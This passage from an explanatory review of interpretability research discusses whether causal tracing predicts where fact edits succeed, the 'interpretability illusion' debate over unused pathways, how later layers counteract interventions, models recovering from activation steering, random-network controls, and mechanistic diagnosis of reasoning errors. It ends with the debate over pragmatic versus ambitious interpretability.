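A larger tracing effect did not predict a higher rewrite score. At layer 6, the layer ROME usually edits in this model, the correlation between the two was slightly negative (−0.13), and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variation in scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 percent.

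These two percentages exaggerate the contrast. The average score was above 96 percent at every layer tested except the last, so most of the variation probably comes from failures at that layer, leaving little for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across all combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5 percent of the variation on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

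Tracing may correctly show which layers carry a fact during a run without showing which layer is best to change. One explanation is that a model builds up information about a fact over many layers, and a strong edit in one layer can override what the others contribute.

The rewrite score measures only whether the model repeats the new answer. Location can matter more when the model has to reason with that answer. In the experiments on two-step questions, the layer of a ROME edit strongly affected whether GPT-J could use the new fact, and in which step. In mathematics, however, Constructive Circuit Amplification gained about as much when training could change any component as when it could change only the located ones.

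### Repairs through an unused pathway

Why would an edit work in a layer that doesn't store the fact? Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give one answer, based on patching along a single direction $v$ of length 1:

$$\tilde{h} = h_{\text{target}} + (v \cdot h_{\text{source}} - v \cdot h_{\text{target}})\, v$$

This replaces only the part of the activation that lies along $v$. It can change the answer only if the two runs' activations differ along $v$ and $v$ influences the output. Makelov and colleagues show that these two properties can come from unrelated components of the same direction.

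Their smallest example is a network that outputs whatever number $x$ it receives. It computes three activations, $(x, 0, x)$, and outputs the third plus twice the second. The third activation carries the number to the output. The first doesn't affect the output, and the second would if it weren't always zero.

Suppose a researcher runs the network on 1 and on 5, then patches from the second run into the first along a direction that mixes the first two activations equally. The activations change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The output changes because the difference in the first activation, which doesn't affect the output itself, switches on the second, which is normally unused. The patch seems to show where the network stores its input, even though the third activation, which carries the number, is still 1.

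In GPT-2 Small, each MLP layer has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of its neuron activation space have no effect on the layer's output.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in unfinished sentences that introduce two people, such as Mary and John, and end with John giving a bottle of milk to someone. GPT-2 Small completes them with the other name, "Mary". Earlier research had found that the model uses a signal about which of the two names came first, and that the MLP in layer 8 contributes almost nothing to it. Makelov's team trained one direction in that MLP, and another in the residual stream after it, to reverse the signal. The table shows how much of the model's preference for Mary over John each patch removed. A value above 100 percent means the model preferred John on average.

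| Location | Trained direction | Direction without its disconnected part | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP in layer 8 | 46.7% | 13.5% | −8% |
| Residual stream after layer 8 | 140.7% | 127.5% | 123.6% |

The disconnected part is the part that later computation can't use. Removing it should make no difference, but doing so eliminated most of the MLP direction's effect. Patching the whole MLP didn't make the model more likely to answer "John" either. The direction in the residual stream passed both checks, with the disconnected part approximated as whatever three important attention heads cannot read.

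They then connected this to fact editing by showing that, in a range of middle layers of GPT-2 XL, changing activations along one direction could closely imitate ROME's edits. When they removed the disconnected part of that direction, rewrite scores fell below 0.1 percent. ROME may therefore succeed in so many layers because it can activate an unused pathway in each, whether or not the fact is stored there.

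Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". Several of them developed the method that Makelov and colleagues used to train the directions. They argue that sound directions also fail the test. In the small network, even the third activation has a part that cannot affect the output, and patching along the rest gives 1.8 instead of 5.

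That figure depends on how the remaining direction is scaled. Wu and colleagues left it shorter than length 1. The patching formula requires length 1, and rescaling the direction to that length gives 5, so the third activation passes the test. But the misleading direction then passes too, because only one direction affects the output in a network with one output number, so the small network can't show whether the test works.

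Wu and colleagues' other objection is stronger. The MLP patch made GPT-2 choose the other name in only 4.2 percent of cases, compared with 74.8 percent for the direction in the residual stream. They interpret the patch's low rate as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several parts of the model share the job of choosing the name, so removing half of the lead is a large effect for one part.

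Even when a repair works on new problems, the pathway it uses can matter to someone who only wants right answers. A repair that opens an unused pathway produces activations that don't occur in normal use, and later layers may handle them badly on other inputs. Its success also doesn't confirm that the researchers found the fault. AdaRAS, which steers 50 selected neurons, is worth checking for this. One test is to shift every neuron in the same layers by the difference in its activation between right and wrong attempts. If that has no effect, steering the 50 neurons might work only because it leaves out others that normally cancel their effect.

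### Later layers that counteract a change

A change in the right place can also fail because the rest of the model compensates. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied this in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. On 1,209 factual prompts, the researchers replaced one layer's attention output with its output from a different prompt, then measured how much each later layer's contribution to the model's top answer changed.

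In the middle layers, these later changes restored about 70 percent of the lost support. Some of the recovery came from a later attention layer that favoured the answer more strongly. The rest came from late MLP layers, which normally reduce the score of the leading token and now reduced it less. This backup behaviour appeared even though the model was trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and which researchers had suspected was the cause.

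Compensation on this scale would weaken a repair that silences a faulty component. In the invented bracket example, three sound heads added 3 to the right token's lead and a faulty head subtracted 4. Silencing the faulty head should raise the lead from −1 to +3. If later layers cancelled 70 percent of that change, the lead would reach only +0.2, and the right token's probability would be 55 percent instead of 95 percent. However, McGrath and colleagues removed support for answers, and nobody knows whether models compensate as much when a repair removes the cause of an error.

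Some of this counteraction happens even when nobody intervenes. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, including Llama, Gemma and Qwen, each layer tended to cancel part of what the layer before it added. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' additions was about −0.2, where −1 means exactly opposite directions. In Llama 3.1 8B, this cancellation was especially common at numbers and punctuation, so it may be relevant to arithmetic.

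When Patrawala and colleagues doubled one layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed the contribution, the next layer sometimes pushed the same way the missing layer would have. The response also varied by direction. If a researcher adds a push of size $\alpha$ and the next layer responds with $\lambda\alpha$ along the same direction, what remains is

$$\alpha + \lambda\alpha = (1+\lambda)\,\alpha$$

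Many of the directions most prominent in a layer's output had $\lambda$ near −1, so the next layer would remove almost all of the push. Another group had $\lambda$ near 0.5, so the push would grow by half.

This could explain why steering sometimes needs very high strengths, up to ten times a feature's highest normal activation in earlier research. Patrawala and colleagues suggest choosing directions that the next layer does not change, but did not test this on a steering task.

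### Models that go back to the question

Models can also recover from steering as they write. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain everyday subjects while steering them towards unrelated SAE features. In one example, they asked Llama 3.3 70B how to calculate probability and steered it towards body positions. The model started describing standing and sitting, wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!", and then explained probability, even though the steering was still on.

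Llama 3.3 70B restarted and improved in 3.8 percent of 4,877 steered answers. The four smaller models did so in less than 1 percent. None of the 7,892 answers without steering included a restart.

When McKenzie and colleagues gave an unsteered model the beginning of an off-topic answer, it restarted 7 to 13.5 percent of the time, more often than the steered model did in the same test. The text alone was evidently enough to prompt a correction, so the result doesn't show that the model detects changes to its activations. They also used features chosen to be irrelevant, so steering towards a correct step in a calculation might never cause a restart.

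The experiment also shows that steering strength is hard to choose. McKenzie and colleagues had to calibrate it separately for each feature, because using one setting for all of them turned some answers into gibberish and hardly changed others.

The repairs in earlier sections were similarly uneven across problems. In the study of sign errors, for example, subtracting a "minus" direction worked far better on some types of problem than on others, and on one model's calculus problems it also reversed every correct minus sign. Steering can therefore improve the average result while making whole groups of problems worse.

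Few of the repair studies compare steering with a well-chosen prompt. The test of fixed back-patching did, and asking the model to write out its reasoning worked better than the patching. In McKenzie and colleagues' experiment, telling Llama 3.3 70B to get back on track if it noticed itself going off-topic partly overcame the steering. The share of answers that restarted and improved rose from 3.8 to 14.8 percent. A prompt takes so little effort to try that any proposed repair should have to outperform one, although neither result shows that prompting always beats steering.

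### Explanations of random networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The researchers had tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests, so some locations passed by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the exercise on BERT, an older language model, with random weights. The network had learned nothing, but standard methods still found signs of sentiment in its activations for 300 sentences from film reviews. Several measurements correlated with whether a review was positive, and a probe predicted sentiment better than chance.

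The correlations are easy to dismiss as chance. At the usual 5 percent threshold, 1,000 unrelated measurements would produce about 50 false findings, and a standard correction removes most of them. The probe's result is harder to dismiss because it may reflect real information. Even a network with random weights turns different words into different activations, so a probe can learn which words appear in negative reviews. Its success shows that the activations carry information about the words, but not that the network has learned to work out sentiment.

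According to the paper, other researchers have found apparently meaningful SAE features and circuits in random networks too. Similarly, Makelov and colleagues replaced an MLP layer's weights with random ones and could still find a direction in that layer that strongly changed the model's answer.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes running the same analysis on randomised versions of the network and checking whether the real one gives a clearly stronger result. With $B$ randomised versions, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(B+1)$, so 20 are enough to get below 0.05. Controls that need less compute include shuffling the labels and randomising only one block of the network.

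The random-network control can test the search for a fault but not the repair, because a random network has no right answers to restore. In the triage study, for example, a probe on a randomised copy of Qwen would show how much of the original probe's AUROC of 0.98 could come from vocabulary alone.

Several incompatible explanations can fit the same behaviour, and randomised networks don't solve this larger problem. The two accounts of why Llama ranks 9.11 above 9.8 may be an example. If a network has several pathways that can each produce an answer, successfully repairing one doesn't rule out the others. The paper recommends using more targeted interventions and reporting all the explanations that remain possible instead of choosing one.

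Some researchers think that better methods will solve these problems without a new statistical framework. The paper replies that many of the improvements so far, such as limiting how complex a probe can be, are themselves statistical corrections. It also exempts exploratory research, which aims to produce hypotheses rather than test them.

### Which errors can one patch correct?

Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026), in *Fragile Reasoning*, tried to predict from a model's internals how hard its errors would be to repair. Their method, Mechanistic Perturbation Diagnostics, starts with 677 GSM8K problems, each paired with a version that changes only the characters' names or the format of the numbers, such as "$5" to "5 dollars". They looked for "flips", where a model solves the original but not the reworded version.

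For 60 flips per model, they copied activations from the original problem into the reworded one, at the tokens that differed. They also tried deleting the output of one attention or MLP layer at a time. From the results, they assigned each model a type of failure:

- **Localised:** patching corrects more than half of the flips.
- **Distributed:** patching corrects fewer than a tenth, and deleting attention layers helps more often than deleting MLP layers.
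- **Entangled:** patching corrects fewer than a tenth, and deleting MLP layers helps more often.

They then tried to repair the flips by steering along the average difference between original and reworded problems, or by training a few selected layers. The last column gives the better of the two results.

| Model | Type | Pairs that flipped | Corrected by patching | Corrected by deleting an MLP layer | Corrected by best repair |
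|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Localised | 33.5% | 43 of 60 | 46 of 60 | 27 of 222 (12.2%) |
| Mistral 7B | Distributed | 45.1% | 3 of 60 | 21 of 60 | 16 of 305 (5.2%) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Entangled | 28.8% | 0 of 60 | 29 of 60 | 14 of 195 (7.2%) |

In the Llama row, patching corrected 72 percent of the flips, but the best repair corrected only 12 percent. Patching uses activations from a problem that the model has just solved, which may already contain the answer. A practical repair does not have those activations, so a high patching score is a poor guide to how many errors a repair will correct.

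Han and colleagues conclude that their types predict which errors can be repaired, because localised errors were the easiest to repair. But each type is represented by a single model, so any other difference between the models could explain the result. The gap between Llama and Qwen is also small enough to be due to chance.

Some of the errors that deletion corrected may have been close calls that almost any disturbance could correct. Patching corrected none of Qwen's 60 flips, but deleting a whole MLP layer, a much cruder change, corrected 29. Each flip had 28 chances to be corrected, one per layer. Han and colleagues don't report a comparison with random changes of similar size. They also don't report how many reworded problems changed from wrong to right, which would show how much of the flipping is ordinary instability.

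The repair results have gaps too. Han and colleagues do not report how many right answers became wrong after steering or training. They report that ROME edits to Qwen corrected −2 of 180 flips. A count of corrections cannot be negative, so some of the figures may be net changes. Most of the edited problems they checked had malformed answers.

The study also introduces the Cascading Amplification Index, which uses the logit lens to compare a model's predictions for the two versions of a problem, layer by layer. The index is the share of steps at which the gap between predictions grows, counting from the first layer where the top predictions differ. If the gap grew at 12 of 20 steps, the index would be 0.6.

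A higher index was weakly associated with flips. Its AUROC was 0.679 for Mistral, 0.593 for Llama and 0.560 for Qwen, where 0.5 is chance. For Qwen, the position of the first differing layer was a better predictor, at 0.605. Computing the index also requires running the model on both versions of a problem, and anyone who has both versions could simply check whether the model's answers agree.

### Practical results or understanding?

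How much this matters depends partly on what interpretability is for. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team explained why it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer models. The team recommends testing research on proxy tasks, which are measurable stand-ins for a larger goal. It also recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting, steering, probing or reading the written reasoning, and moving to more complex tools only when those fail.

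Neel Nanda, one of the researchers behind the work on unused pathways, leads the team. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, he described the aim as research that addresses safety problems in current models. According to Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him in 2025, Nanda thinks the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead" because he sees no clear path to a deep and reliable understanding of what AI systems are thinking.

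By this standard, a repair that works through an unused pathway is acceptable if it corrects enough errors, makes few right answers wrong and does better than a prompt. Few of the repairs in earlier sections have passed all three tests.

One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that the uses of major discoveries are nearly impossible to predict. Newton and Darwin could hardly have planned their work around its eventual effects. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 critique, argues that interpretability has overhead that simpler methods avoid, so judging both by the same scores favours methods that improve the scores over those that produce understanding.

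The study of carrying digits in long addition illustrates the disagreement. Its repair corrected only some of the wrong digits, and a calculator would do far better. But the study also gave a specific, testable account of why the model makes mistakes, which a score for the repair doesn't measure.

Others think the ambitious programme is more promising than it looks. In October, *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, described a blog post by Nick Cammarata of the AI company Goodfire. Cammarata argues that researchers have misread neural network structures that seemed hopelessly tangled. The main example is a neuron in Inception v1, an early image-recognition model, that responds to both cars and cats. Cammarata says this neuron responds to a V shape found in both, whereas researchers had treated such neurons as a sign of intractable complexity.

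The critics quoted in the summary were not persuaded. Chris Potts of Stanford University, one of the researchers who replied to Makelov and colleagues, called the post little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of leading models' inner workings. Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture. Cammarata agrees that some readers have taken the claims too far, and says it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. Technical results on modern language models are still to come.

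The neurons that Transluce blamed for the 9.8 error would make a good test case. If those neurons all respond to something simpler than their labels suggest, researchers should be able to predict which other questions the model would get wrong when the neurons are turned down.
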